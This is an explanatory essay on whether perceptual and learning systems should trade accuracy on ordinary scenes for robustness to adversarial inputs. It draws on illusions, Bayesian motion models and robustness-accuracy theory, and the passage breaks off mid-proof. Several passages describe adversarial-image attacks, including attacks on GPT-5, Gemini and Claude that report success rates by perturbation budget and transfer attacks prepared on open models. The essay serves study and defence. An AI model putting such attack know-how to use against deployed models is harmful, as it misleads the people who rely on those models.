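# Whether a perceptual or learning system should favour accuracy on common scenes over accuracy on adversarially constructed ones

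## Common scenes, constructed scenes and two measures of accuracy

A person looking at a street and a computer program that labels photographs must both work out what is in the world from an ambiguous image. Both usually succeed on common scenes, which are the inputs a system ordinarily receives, but can fail on constructed inputs, which someone has designed to fool the system or demonstrate an error. The typical failure in people is a visual illusion, a percept that differs systematically from what is physically there. Machine learning models typically fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered deliberately, often slightly, to make a model err.

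The checker-shadow illusion, by the MIT vision scientist Edward Adelson, shows a green cylinder casting a shadow across a checkerboard. Tile A, in the light, looks darker than tile B, in the shadow, but the two are the same shade of grey, according to the Illusions Index's *Adelson's Checker-Shadow Illusion*. Bach's *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion* dates the picture to 1995 and adds that a viewer who gets the comparison wrong is sensibly judging the material of the tiles, whatever the lighting.

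The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would push GoogLeNet, an image classifier, away from the right answer. They then shifted every value in the harmful direction by about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. People can't see the change, but GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, prints these figures beside the pictures. Altered images can still fool newer models. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) gave an altered panda photograph to GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all three described a dog.

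Should a designer make a system slightly less accurate on ordinary scenes to remove some of these errors? The question is hard partly because the designer may not face that trade-off. Some errors might be removable without any loss of accuracy on ordinary scenes, while others might remain however much accuracy the designer gave up.

### Why seeing takes assumptions

Geisler and Kersten (2002), in *Illusions, perception and Bayes*, give a simple example of an ambiguous image. A circle slanted away from the viewer and an ellipse facing the viewer can put exactly the same image on the retina, so the image alone can't show which one is there.

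The checkerboard raises the same problem with light instead of shape. A white surface in shadow may send less light to the eye than a black surface in full sun, so the visual system can't identify the paint from the amount of light alone. Adelson's explanation on the Perceptual Science Group @ MIT website lists other clues it uses. A check lighter than its neighbours probably has light paint. A soft edge is probably the edge of a shadow, and a sharp one is probably a change of paint. Using these clues, viewers correctly judge the paint on the pictured board but misjudge the ink on the page.

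In 1867 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz named this process unconscious inference. The viewer draws a conclusion from evidence and background knowledge, but does so automatically and cannot inspect the steps or stop the process. Helmholtz's example was the sunset, when people see the sun go down even though they know that the horizon is moving.

Bayesian statistics expresses this idea as a calculation. In an invented example, the outline on the retina is an oval half as tall as it is wide, and only a round plate tilted away by 60 degrees or an oval sign facing the viewer could have produced it. The prior is the probability of each state of the world before the present evidence comes in. Here, plates make up 90% of the objects and oval signs 10%. The likelihood is the probability of the present evidence under each possible state. It is 0.1 for the plate, because a plate can lie at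 many angles and only a few of them give this outline, and 0.6 for the sign, which gives it more often. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.09 for the plate and 0.06 for the sign. Rescaling these to add up to one gives the posterior, the probability of each state once the evidence is in, which is 60% for the plate and 40% for the sign.

"Plate" is then the better guess, and it is wrong four times in ten. No other rule does better with this outline, so guessing "plate" is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it has the lowest possible average error for a given distribution of inputs. The best guess can change if some errors are worse than others. A loss function assigns a number to each kind of error according to how bad it is. If missing a sign is twice as bad as missing a plate, the expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for answering "plate" and 0.6 for answering "sign", so "sign" becomes the better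 guess. In Geisler and Kersten's account, an ideal observer combines the prior, the likelihood and the loss function to pick the interpretation with the lowest expected loss.

If a prankster who knows the plain rule puts up only oval signs, an observer who was right about this outline 60% of the time will be wrong every time. This happens because the prankster has changed the distribution of inputs, not because the rule has got worse. The rule was optimal only for the old distribution.

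### The two measures

Researchers who test classifiers keep two scores, and *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) gives them their usual names. Let $f$ be the system, $x$ an input, $y$ the correct label for it, and $D$ the distribution of ordinary inputs. Standard accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SA}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}\big].$$

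The bold 1 equals one when the statement in braces is true and zero when it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over inputs drawn from $D$. Standard accuracy, which many papers call clean accuracy, is therefore the share of ordinary, unaltered test inputs that the model gets right.

Robust accuracy lets an attacker alter each input first:

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\varepsilon}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big].$$

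Here $\delta$ is the alteration, a list of small amounts to add to the pixel values, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest of those amounts, ignoring sign. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far the attacker may alter an input. The minimum is the score under the worst permitted alteration, so an input scores one only if the system stays right under all of them. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) expresses the same two measures as losses, with a maximum over errors in place of the minimum; subtracting each loss from one gives the accuracies above.

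Suppose a model labels nine out of ten photographs correctly, and an attacker working within the budget can make it mislabel four of those nine. Its standard accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because the attacker is always allowed to leave the picture unchanged. The two are equal when the budget is zero, as *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) notes for the corresponding errors.

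A common budget is 8/255. Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the published scores of 98 models trained on attacked examples and tested at this budget on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They averaged 87.5% standard accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy. On average, then, even models trained to resist attack classified about a third of the pictures correctly only when the pictures were unaltered.

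The size of the budget matters a great deal. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried to make each of their three models describe a picture of the attacker's choosing, using 100 pairs of pictures, and succeeded this often:

| Budget | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

Their threshold for success was lenient. With the strictest one they tried, the bottom row falls to 28%, 29% and 7%. But people who judged 300 outputs from a variant of the attack agreed with the lenient threshold about 94% of the time. These figures also can't be converted into robust accuracy, because it is easier to make the model wrong than to make it give a particular wrong answer.

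Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that robust accuracy is still an average over ordinary starting pictures and guarantees nothing about any one of them. A model with 99% robust accuracy fails from one starting picture in a hundred, and an attacker who can choose the starting picture will pick one of those failures. Testers also have to rely on approximate methods to find the worst alteration, so a weak search makes a model seem more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than first reported.

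The limit on how much an image may be altered is a rough measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a human viewer, but for most photographs it is an enormous change by this measure. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes bounded alteration as a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, and warns against treating it as a model of real security.

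### Who supplied the input

Unusual inputs differ in where they come from, and for a designer this matters more than how odd they look.

Some rare scenes occur naturally, without anyone trying to fool the car. Gilmer and colleagues mention stop signs blown over by the wind and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. A large enough sample of ordinary driving contains such scenes in the right proportion, so standard accuracy already counts them, but it gives them very little weight. If one scene in ten thousand has a fallen sign, a system that fails on every one loses a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. When the failure could kill someone, the remedy is to weight that error more heavily in the loss function, which doesn't require a theory of opponents.

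Other inputs, such as Adelson's checkerboard and the 2014 panda image, were made to demonstrate an error. Their makers wanted to learn how a system works, and nobody gains when a viewer misjudges a grey tile. These inputs hardly ever occur outside laboratories, lectures and puzzle books, so errors on them do almost no direct harm. They are useful as evidence of how the system will behave elsewhere.

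The last group comes from opponents who gain from the system's errors. Spammers draw their advertisements as images to get past text filters. Pirates crop a pay-per-view boxing match, or film it off a television screen, to evade copyright software. The frequency of these inputs depends on the system's weaknesses, because an opponent looks for an input that works and then repeats it. A type of message that the filter gets wrong can appear once in a million test messages and then make up most of the following week's mail. Past averages are therefore a poor guide to future errors, and people who run malware detectors seem to know this. According to Gilmer and colleagues, they often assume that a motivated attacker can beat the detector, and use it where attackers have little reason to try.

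The same picture can belong to different groups depending on who uses it. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents an image with an alteration too small to see, which changes a model's answer from "a military tank" to "an ambulance". The paper uses the image as a demonstration, but an army that painted the same pattern on its vehicles would be an opponent, assuming the pattern still worked when painted and exposed to the weather. This is why Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as one that an adversary supplied, whether or not the image has any special property.

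### Two opening positions

Some researchers accept errors on contrived inputs as a consequence of good guessing. Adelson says his own illusion demonstrates "the success rather than the failure of the visual system". Vision measures light poorly, but people need to recognise objects far more often than they need to measure light. Geisler and Kersten make the same argument about motion illusions that had looked like defects. They discuss a model by Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson in which such illusions are the best available guesses, and they call the illusions "optimal adaptations rather than mistakes".

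Some of these errors are useful. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions in Humans and AI*, describe how the eye exaggerates contrast at the boundary between light and dark, which helps radiologists find faint edges between tissues. They also describe road markings that slow drivers down by making them feel they are going faster than they are. A viewer without these tendencies would lose the benefits. The forum post *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors* similarly argues that some pictures show hidden depth when the viewer's eyes converge correctly, and a viewer who saw only the flat print could never find the shape.

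The argument for tolerating errors on constructed scenes is more practical for machines. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign detector that does worse on real signs in order to resist invisible alterations. An attacker who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. In 2018 they looked for a real product whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, but found no compelling example.

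The opposing view is that these errors reveal a weakness that attackers will exploit. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote of "fundamental blind spots" in training methods and compared a standard classifier to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data but exposed as a fake on unusual inputs. They also noted that one altered picture often fools several models with different designs and training data, so an attacker can practise on a model they own. In one version of their attack, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy prepared the pictures on freely available models without consulting the commercial ones, and at 16/255 still fooled the commercial models 93%, 81% and 64% of the time. Human vision can be exploited too. Yang and colleagues point to advertisers who mislead buyers with tricks of scale and contrast.

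The tolerant view of illusions applies to machines only to the extent that adversarial errors resemble illusions. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) see a real similarity in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. On one explanation, both move the input away from natural ones, to where habits that usually help lead to mistakes. They also cite evidence that some pictures that fool networks fool people who see them only briefly. But people craft illusions by hand, while an algorithm computes the adversarial alteration for a particular picture. A commenter on the forum post adds that an adversarial picture can seemingly produce almost any wrong label, whereas illusions produce a small set of errors that make sense once explained.

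Mistaking a panda for a gibbon is harder to defend than misjudging the checkerboard, where a pale tile in shadow is a reasonable interpretation. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the panda error has no comparable justification. Digital images already discard differences below a certain size, so when classes are well separated, it is not rational for a classifier to change its answer over smaller alterations. If they are right, the error does not improve accuracy on ordinary photographs, and a designer should be able to remove it without reducing that accuracy. But they also reported in 2014 that no model had resisted such inputs while keeping the best accuracy on unaltered ones.

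## How the best guess for common scenes produces a motion illusion

Adelson defends the checkerboard error as the result of a habit that usually serves people well. That defence is hard to check because nobody can write down everything that goes into judging what shade a surface is painted. Motion is simple enough that a few lines of algebra give the best guess of an object's speed and show how large the errors in that guess become on unusual scenes.

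### The aperture problem and the rhombus

A person watching a long straight edge through a small hole can't tell which way it is moving. If the edge slides along its own length, nothing in the hole changes, so only motion at right angles to the edge is visible. A diagonal edge moving right can look exactly like the same edge moving up, or moving diagonally at a lower speed. Vision scientists call this the aperture problem. It arises in the first stages of vision because they measure motion in small patches, and most patches of an outline contain a single edge.

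A shape with edges at two angles resolves the ambiguity in principle, since only the true velocity fits both. Older theories proposed that the visual system finds this common velocity, averages the motions at right angles to the edges, or follows a landmark such as a corner. *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) showed that none of these rules alone matches what people see. When a thin rhombus moves horizontally, people see it move horizontally if it has high contrast, meaning that its brightness differs strongly from the background's, but diagonally if it is faint. A fat rhombus seems to move horizontally at either contrast.

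Weiss and colleagues looked for one calculation that would give all the results. They argue that an explanation with separate rules, such as averaging for thin, faint shapes and finding the common velocity for all others, can fit any experiment if it has enough of them, and so predicts very little.

### An estimator from two assumptions

The calculation starts from the idea that a moving point keeps its brightness. Let $I_x$ and $I_y$ be how steeply brightness changes across the image, horizontally and vertically, and let $I_t$ be how fast it changes over time at a fixed spot. If the image moves with velocity $(v_x, v_y)$, then over a short interval $I_xv_x+I_yv_y+I_t=0$. (Displays of the reverse-phi illusion break this rule by swapping light and dark between frames.)

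Real measurements never satisfy the equation exactly. Weiss and colleagues assume that the mismatch is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives the likelihood

$$P(I\mid \mathbf{v})\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum (I_xv_x+I_yv_y+I_t)^2\Big),$$

where the sum runs over all the points that move together. They also assume that slow motions are more common than fast ones, and express this as a Gaussian prior centred on zero:

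$$P(\mathbf{v})\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{v_x^2+v_y^2}{2\sigma_p^2}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma_p$ is the spread of velocities in the observer's world. Multiplying the two expressions gives the posterior. Its logarithm is quadratic in the velocity, so setting the derivative to zero finds the peak:

$$\mathbf{v}^*=-\begin{pmatrix}\sum I_x^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_p^2} & \sum I_xI_y\\ \sum I_xI_y & \sum I_y^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_p^2}\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}\sum I_xI_t\\ \sum I_yI_t\end{pmatrix}\qquad(1)$$

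The noise and the prior affect the estimate only through the ratio $\sigma/\sigma_p$, the model's single free parameter. Without the term containing this ratio, equation (1) would give the velocity that best fits the measurements. The term moves this estimate towards zero.

The prior shifts the estimate more when contrast is low. Halving the contrast halves every brightness slope, which reduces every sum in the equation to a quarter of its size, while the prior's term stays the same.

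An example shows why this changes the direction of motion as well as the speed. Suppose a rhombus moves right, with its long axis running from upper left to lower right and its sides ten degrees either side of that axis. Its motion has two equal parts, one across the long axis and one along it, but the sides provide about 32 times as much evidence about the part across. At a fairly high contrast, equation (1) might keep 99% of the part across and 75% of the part along, so the estimate points 8 degrees away from horizontal. At a third of that contrast, it keeps 92% and 25%, and the estimate points 30 degrees away. For a fat rhombus, with sides 40 degrees either side of the axis, the error at the lower contrast is under 2 degrees.

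### What the prior costs

In one dimension the matrix disappears. Write $m$ for the measured speed, $S$ for $\sum I_x^2$, and $\lambda$ for $\sigma^2/\sigma_p^2$, the ratio of noise variance to prior variance. Equation (1) becomes

$$v^*=k\,m,\qquad k=\frac{S}{S+\lambda}.$$

$S$ grows with the square of contrast. If $S/\lambda$ is 9, then $k$ is 0.9 and the object seems to move at 90% of its measured speed. If the contrast drops to a third, $S/\lambda$ drops to 1, $k$ drops to 0.5, and the object seems to move at half its measured speed.

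Halving every speed sounds like a bad policy, but it pays on average. Let the prior standard deviation be the unit of speed, so that squared errors come out in units of prior variance. The variance of the measurement is then $\lambda/S$, and for an object whose true speed is $v$ the expected squared error is

$$k^2\,\frac{\lambda}{S}+(1-k)^2v^2.$$

The first term is the error from noise, which shrinking reduces, and the second is the error that shrinking adds. At $k=0.5$ the total is $0.25+0.25v^2$. The average of $v^2$ is 1, so the average error is 0.5. Without the prior, the estimate is $m$ and the error is 1 at every speed, so the prior halves the average error.

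The prior makes estimates less accurate for fast objects. The error is $0.25+0.25v^2$ with the prior and 1 without it, so the prior does worse at speeds above 1.73 in either direction. If the prior is correct, about 8% of cases are that fast. At a speed of 4, the error with the prior is 4.25.

| | Higher contrast, k = 0.9 | A third of that contrast, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error with the prior | 0.10 | 0.50 |
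| Average squared error without it | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Speed beyond which the prior does worse | 1.45 | 1.73 |
| Share of cases beyond that speed | 15% | 8% |
| Squared error at speed 4 with the prior | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Squared error at speed 4 without it | 0.11 | 1.00 |

A speed of 4 should occur about once in 16,000 cases. But someone trying to make this estimator fail would show it only that speed, and it would then do more than four times as badly as an estimator with no prior.

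The estimator without a prior, which reports $m$ unchanged, has a worst error of exactly 1 and is minimax, meaning that no rule has a smaller worst error. Multiplying $m$ by some $k$ below 1 does worse, because $(1-k)^2v^2$ grows without limit as $v$ increases. More generally, any rule's worst error is at least its average error over any population of speeds. For a Gaussian population with variance $V$, the lowest possible average error is $V/(V+1)$, which approaches 1 as $V$ grows, so no rule can have a worst error below 1.

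This assumes that speed has no upper limit. If nothing could move faster than 4, $k=16/17$ would have the smallest worst-case error, 0.94, among rules that multiply by a constant. Even a designer who cared only about the worst case would then rely slightly on the prior. How much more to rely on it depends on how often faint, fast objects appear and how serious errors on them are.

Squared error also treats underestimates and overestimates alike. Geisler and Kersten think the choice of loss function matters little for this model, but add that the right one for an animal is arguably based on fitness, where some errors do far more harm than others. Driving is an obvious example. Weiss and colleagues suggest that the illusion may explain why drivers speed up in fog. *Foggy perception slows us down* confirms that people underestimate speed when contrast drops evenly over the whole scene. But real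 fog hides distant things more than near ones, and the paper reports that it slows drivers down.

### How well the model fits people

Weiss and colleagues tested the rhombus prediction on three people, with 100 presentations each. The rhombuses were all faint and ranged from thin to fat, and the subjects positioned a cursor to show the direction they saw. As the rhombus got fatter, the reported direction moved gradually from diagonal towards horizontal, closely matching the predictions of equation (1). The paper plots one subject's answers and reports a similar effect in the other two.

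The model's close fit is weaker evidence because the researchers set its free parameter by hand. Better evidence is that the pattern of predictions stayed the same when they made the parameter ten times larger or smaller, although the predicted angles changed. No value of the parameter makes the model more accurate on thin rhombuses than on fat ones, or on faint ones than on bold ones.

They then applied the equation to other laboratories' data, resetting the parameter for each experiment. In one experiment, slanted lines moved upward, but the component of their motion at right angles to the lines pointed downward. At low contrast, both the subjects and the model did far worse than chance at telling up from down. In another experiment, a subject watched two overlapping sets of stripes move as one pattern, and for some combinations saw a direction about 55 degrees from the true one. The model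 makes a similar error. The original experimenters had explained each of these two results with a different pair of mechanisms.

The model fits the simplest effect, the apparent slowing of faint stripes, poorly. How fast a faint set of stripes looks relative to a bolder set depends almost entirely on the ratio of their contrasts, and falls roughly in a straight line as that ratio falls. The model predicts a different curve that also changes with overall contrast. Its predictions improved when other researchers measured how strong each contrast looked to each subject and put those values into the model. Geisler and Kersten add that neurons have a limited range, and that evolution and learning can settle on a solution that is only locally optimal.

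A later test was much less favourable to the 2002 model. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, compared several models on the choices of five people. The 2002 model did far worse than their own, and for one subject it barely beat chance. This was partly because the procedure concentrated trials where the two speeds looked equal and the answers were close to random. But the model also predicts the same proportional slowing at every speed, whereas for these subjects the slowing weakened as speed rose.

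### Is the world slow, and does the brain assume so?

The calculation of losses holds only if the prior matches the world, and in 2002 nobody had measured whether it did. Weiss and colleagues said they had no direct evidence for the prior's shape, and Geisler and Kersten called it "an educated guess".

Stocker and Simoncelli inferred people's prior over speeds from how they judged moving patterns. Subjects watched two patches of moving stripes and chose the faster, in up to 72 combinations of speed and contrast with 80 trials each. The scatter in a person's answers gives an estimate of the noise in their visual measurements. Their average error is roughly the variance of that noise times the slope of the prior's logarithm, so once the noise is known, the prior can be inferred from the error.

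All five priors fell as speed rose, as the 2002 model assumed, but they had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, which makes the errors on fast objects smaller. In the example above, the Gaussian prior takes 2 off a measured speed of 4. With the same noise, a prior that falls in proportion to one over speed would take off only about a quarter. People's errors are larger than this because their noise grows with speed, but the model's huge errors on fast objects come largely from the Gaussian shape of its prior.

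Fitting a prior to people's errors can't by itself show that the errors are sensible, since a flexible enough prior would fit almost any errors. Zhang and Stocker (2022), in *Prior Expectations in Visual Speed Perception Predict Encoding Characteristics of Neurons*, constrained the prior further. They assumed efficient coding, in which the nervous system devotes most of its limited capacity to the values that occur most often. The prior then also determines how precisely neurons should distinguish each speed. When they refitted four of the five subjects, the probability of a speed was roughly proportional to one over that speed for every subject. The curve inferred from recordings of 480 neurons in MT, a motion area of the macaque brain, was nearly the same. A model that used the monkeys' curve predicted the human choices about as well as one with a prior fitted to those choices.

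This is good evidence that primate brains favour slow speeds, but it doesn't show that slow speeds are more common in the world. *Perceived speed at low luminance* (Freeman and Powell, 2022) cites statistics from films and videos that support the idea that they are. *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance* (Burge and Geisler, 2015) derived the best estimator from films of natural scenes and known properties of the eye, and it predicted how people perform. According to the review *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, the 2002 model also does better on average with naturalistic images than the same model without a prior. So the prior does seem to improve average accuracy, although the Gaussian figures for that gain are only illustrative.

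Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, reject the idea that these illusions arise because motion in the world is usually slow. They trained a small neural network to judge motion using 64,000 short sequences of sliding photograph patches. Although every speed was equally common in training, the network's estimates showed both the rhombus illusion and the apparent slowing of faint stripes.

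They trace the bias to a property of photographs. Neighbouring points usually have similar brightness, so a slowly moving image changes little from frame to frame, while a fast one changes more. Contrast measured over space and time is therefore higher for fast motion, which makes low contrast a sign of slow motion. When they reversed this link in the training images, a network trained on those images judged faint stripes to be faster. When they kept the link but made fast speeds up to twice as common as slow ones, the network still judged faint stripes to be slower.

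Rideaux and Welchman also tested eight people using stripes whose speed jittered from frame to frame around an unchanged average. The jitter made answers more uncertain than low contrast did, so a general slow-speed prior should have made the jittering stripes look even slower than the low-contrast ones. But jitter had no detectable effect on perceived speed, whereas low contrast reduced it. Eight people is a small sample for ruling out a modest effect of jitter, but the difference between the two conditions was clear. Freeman and Powell, however, found that adding external noise to their own displays did reduce perceived speed, so the kind of noise may matter.

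If Rideaux and Welchman are right, the illusion still comes from fitting common scenes, and they say that a Bayesian model can describe it once the source of the prior is corrected. But the errors would fall on different scenes, namely those whose contrast is low for some reason other than slow motion, whatever their speed. The benefit is also less certain, because the correlation between speed and contrast across 5,000 image sequences was only 0.19, which makes contrast a weak guide to speed. The network also had only one hidden layer. A larger one might learn to correct for contrast, and then the illusion would be a limitation of small networks that a designer could remove without losing accuracy on common scenes.

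### Does low contrast add noise?

The trade-off between this illusion and accuracy on common scenes also requires faint images to give noisier measurements. If low contrast simply made the visual system's speed signal too small, people would see the illusion without any gain in accuracy.

Objects look faster in the dark, which is a reason not to attribute every error in perceived speed to a prior. Freeman and Powell found that a dim set of stripes had to move 15–20% slower than a bright one to look equally fast. If dim images were noisier, a slow-speed prior should have made the dim stripes look slower. Their subjects told speeds apart better in the dark, but only because apparent contrast gave them an extra clue. With that clue removed, they told speeds apart equally well in dim and bright light, and dim stripes still looked faster. Freeman and Powell conclude that people do combine measurements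 with a prior, but that the measurements themselves are wrong in ways that vary with brightness. Nobody has shown that this part of the error comes with any gain in accuracy elsewhere.

A similar problem arises at high speeds. *Perceptual biases are inconsistent with Bayesian encoding of speed* reports that faint stripes look slower when fewer than 8 pass a point each second, but faster at 16 a second. A prior that always favours slower speeds can't produce that reversal. Stocker and Simoncelli note that their model could fit a reversal if the prior rose again at high speeds, though such a prior would be hard to defend as a description of the world.

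The reversal is in dispute. Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014), in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, recount that an experimenter reported it in 1982, failed to reproduce it in 1992 and found it again later. Their six subjects showed no significant reversal at up to 24 stripes a second. However, the slowing weakened with speed when both patterns were faint and strengthened with speed when both were bolder. A single prior can't produce both effects, and their data fitted best when they combined the prior with an older theory, in which perceived speed comes from the ratio of activity in two channels tuned to different rates of flicker.

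The newest objection disputes the claim that low contrast adds noise to speed estimates. Yu, Kemp and Domini (2026), in *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?*, asked people to compare the speeds of a high-contrast pattern and a low-contrast one, with one speed fixed and the other adjusted. They argue that if contrast affects only noise, the smallest difference people can detect should be the same whichever pattern is adjusted. But it was larger when the low-contrast pattern was adjusted. They suggest that low contrast makes the visual response grow less steeply with speed, and may not add noise at all.

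The simple estimator above predicts the same asymmetry, because $k$ is also a slope. With $k$ at 0.9 for the bold pattern and 0.5 for the faint one, the detectable difference is 1.8 times as large when the faint pattern is adjusted. The result therefore counts against theories in which the prior subtracts a fixed amount from each estimate, but it doesn't show whether the estimator is usefully shrinking noisy measurements or uselessly shrinking clean ones. Distinguishing the two would require measuring the noise separately from the slope.

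### Errors that point away from common values

A preference for common scenes can also push estimates away from what is common. Vertical and horizontal edges outnumber slanted ones in natural scenes, and people judge tilt most precisely near those two directions. Yet they see a line tilted slightly from vertical as more tilted than it is, whereas the formula for speed would pull their estimate towards vertical.

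Efficient coding can explain the difference. If the visual system devotes most of its capacity to angles near the vertical, a given amount of internal noise corresponds to a small range of angles on the vertical side of a tilted line and a larger range on the other side. The angles that could have produced a given response therefore extend further on the side away from the vertical, and the best estimate shifts in that direction, by more when there is more noise.

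In *Shared visual illusions between humans and artificial neural networks*, Benjamin, Qiu and colleagues (2019) looked for the same bias in networks trained only to label photographs. The early layers of one network, AlexNet, were most sensitive to changes in tilt near vertical and horizontal. When the researchers trained an extra layer to estimate tilt, its estimates erred away from those directions, especially for noisier images. They also tested another network, VGG16, on two classic illusions. In the Zöllner illusion, short slanting strokes make parallel lines seem to converge or diverge, and in the Hering illusion, a fan of lines makes straight lines seem to bend. The tilt estimates from VGG16 were wrong in the same direction as people's.

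Nobody had trained these networks to see as people do. According to Benjamin and colleagues, any system with limited resources lowers its average error by being precise about common values, and then makes errors of this kind on rarer ones. They add that the task also matters. If the labels depended on spotting 45-degree angles, a network would devote extra capacity to those angles even if they were rare.

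## Testing whether a task forces a choice between the two accuracies

The speed estimator had to give up accuracy on fast objects to gain accuracy on average. More data would not have helped, because it already had the true distribution of speeds. A classifier may face the same choice, or it may only appear to, because its designer trained it badly or on too few examples. Theorists have constructed tasks that force this choice and tasks that don't, and a designer needs to know which kind a real task resembles.

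### A task that forces the choice

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe an artificial task in which no classifier can score very well on both measures. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature usually equals the label, and $d$ further features each carry a faint trace of it:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p=0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

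Each weak feature is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by a small amount $\eta$ towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of them and $\eta$ is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. Averaging them all keeps the shift at 0.03 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for standard accuracy will therefore rely mostly on the weak features.

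An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06, which is twice $\eta$, can subtract 0.06 from every weak feature of a +1 input. This moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03, the same as for a −1 input, so their average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. Tsipras and colleagues call the weak features non-robust because they predict the label on common inputs, but a small change makes them predict the wrong one.

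They proved that if a classifier's standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and the budget is at least $2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p=0.95$ the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The 19 arises because some attacked inputs look the same as ordinary inputs from the other class. If an attacker reverses the weak features of a +1 input whose first feature is right, the input has a first feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. An ordinary −1 input whose first feature is wrong looks the same, so a classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. Inputs whose first feature disagrees with their weak features make up 95% of attacked inputs but 5% of ordinary ones. Giving up one point of standard accuracy can therefore add at most 19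 points of robust accuracy.

A classifier that uses only the first feature scores 95% on both measures, which is the highest robust accuracy possible here. Giving up about five points of standard accuracy raises robust accuracy from almost zero to 95%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, when the weak features are slightly stronger, adversarial training produces this trade-off in a common type of linear classifier. Adversarial training fits a model to examples altered during training to make it fail. Standard training leaves the same classifier below 1% robust accuracy. More data can't help, because the limit applies even to the Bayes-optimal classifier.

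In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue that recognising photographs does not force a choice between standard and robust accuracy. They reason that an alteration people can't see can't change their answer, so a person is already an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had already answered this argument. They noted that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that a classifier can have both good accuracy and robustness, but not that a machine can keep the last few points of its standard accuracy under attack.

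### How far apart the classes are

The artificial task forces a choice because a small alteration can move a +1 input to where ordinary −1 inputs lie. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for this kind of overlap between classes in four collections of labelled pictures. They measured the distance from each training picture to the nearest training picture with a different label. Distance is again the largest difference in any pixel value, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest such distance in a collection is its separation. An attacker can move each of two pictures by the full budget, so the separation has to exceed twice the budget to keep the classes apart.

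| Collection | Usual budget | Separation | Separation divided by twice the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

The figures for the last two collections leave out a few bad examples. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples because one picture appeared twice with different labels and another was mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet had three duplicated pictures and two very noisy ones.

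They then proved that separated classes don't force a choice. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Some classifier then has perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at a budget of $r$. To construct it, let $X_i$ be the set of all inputs in class $i$, give each input $x$ the scores

$$f_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,X_i)}{r},$$

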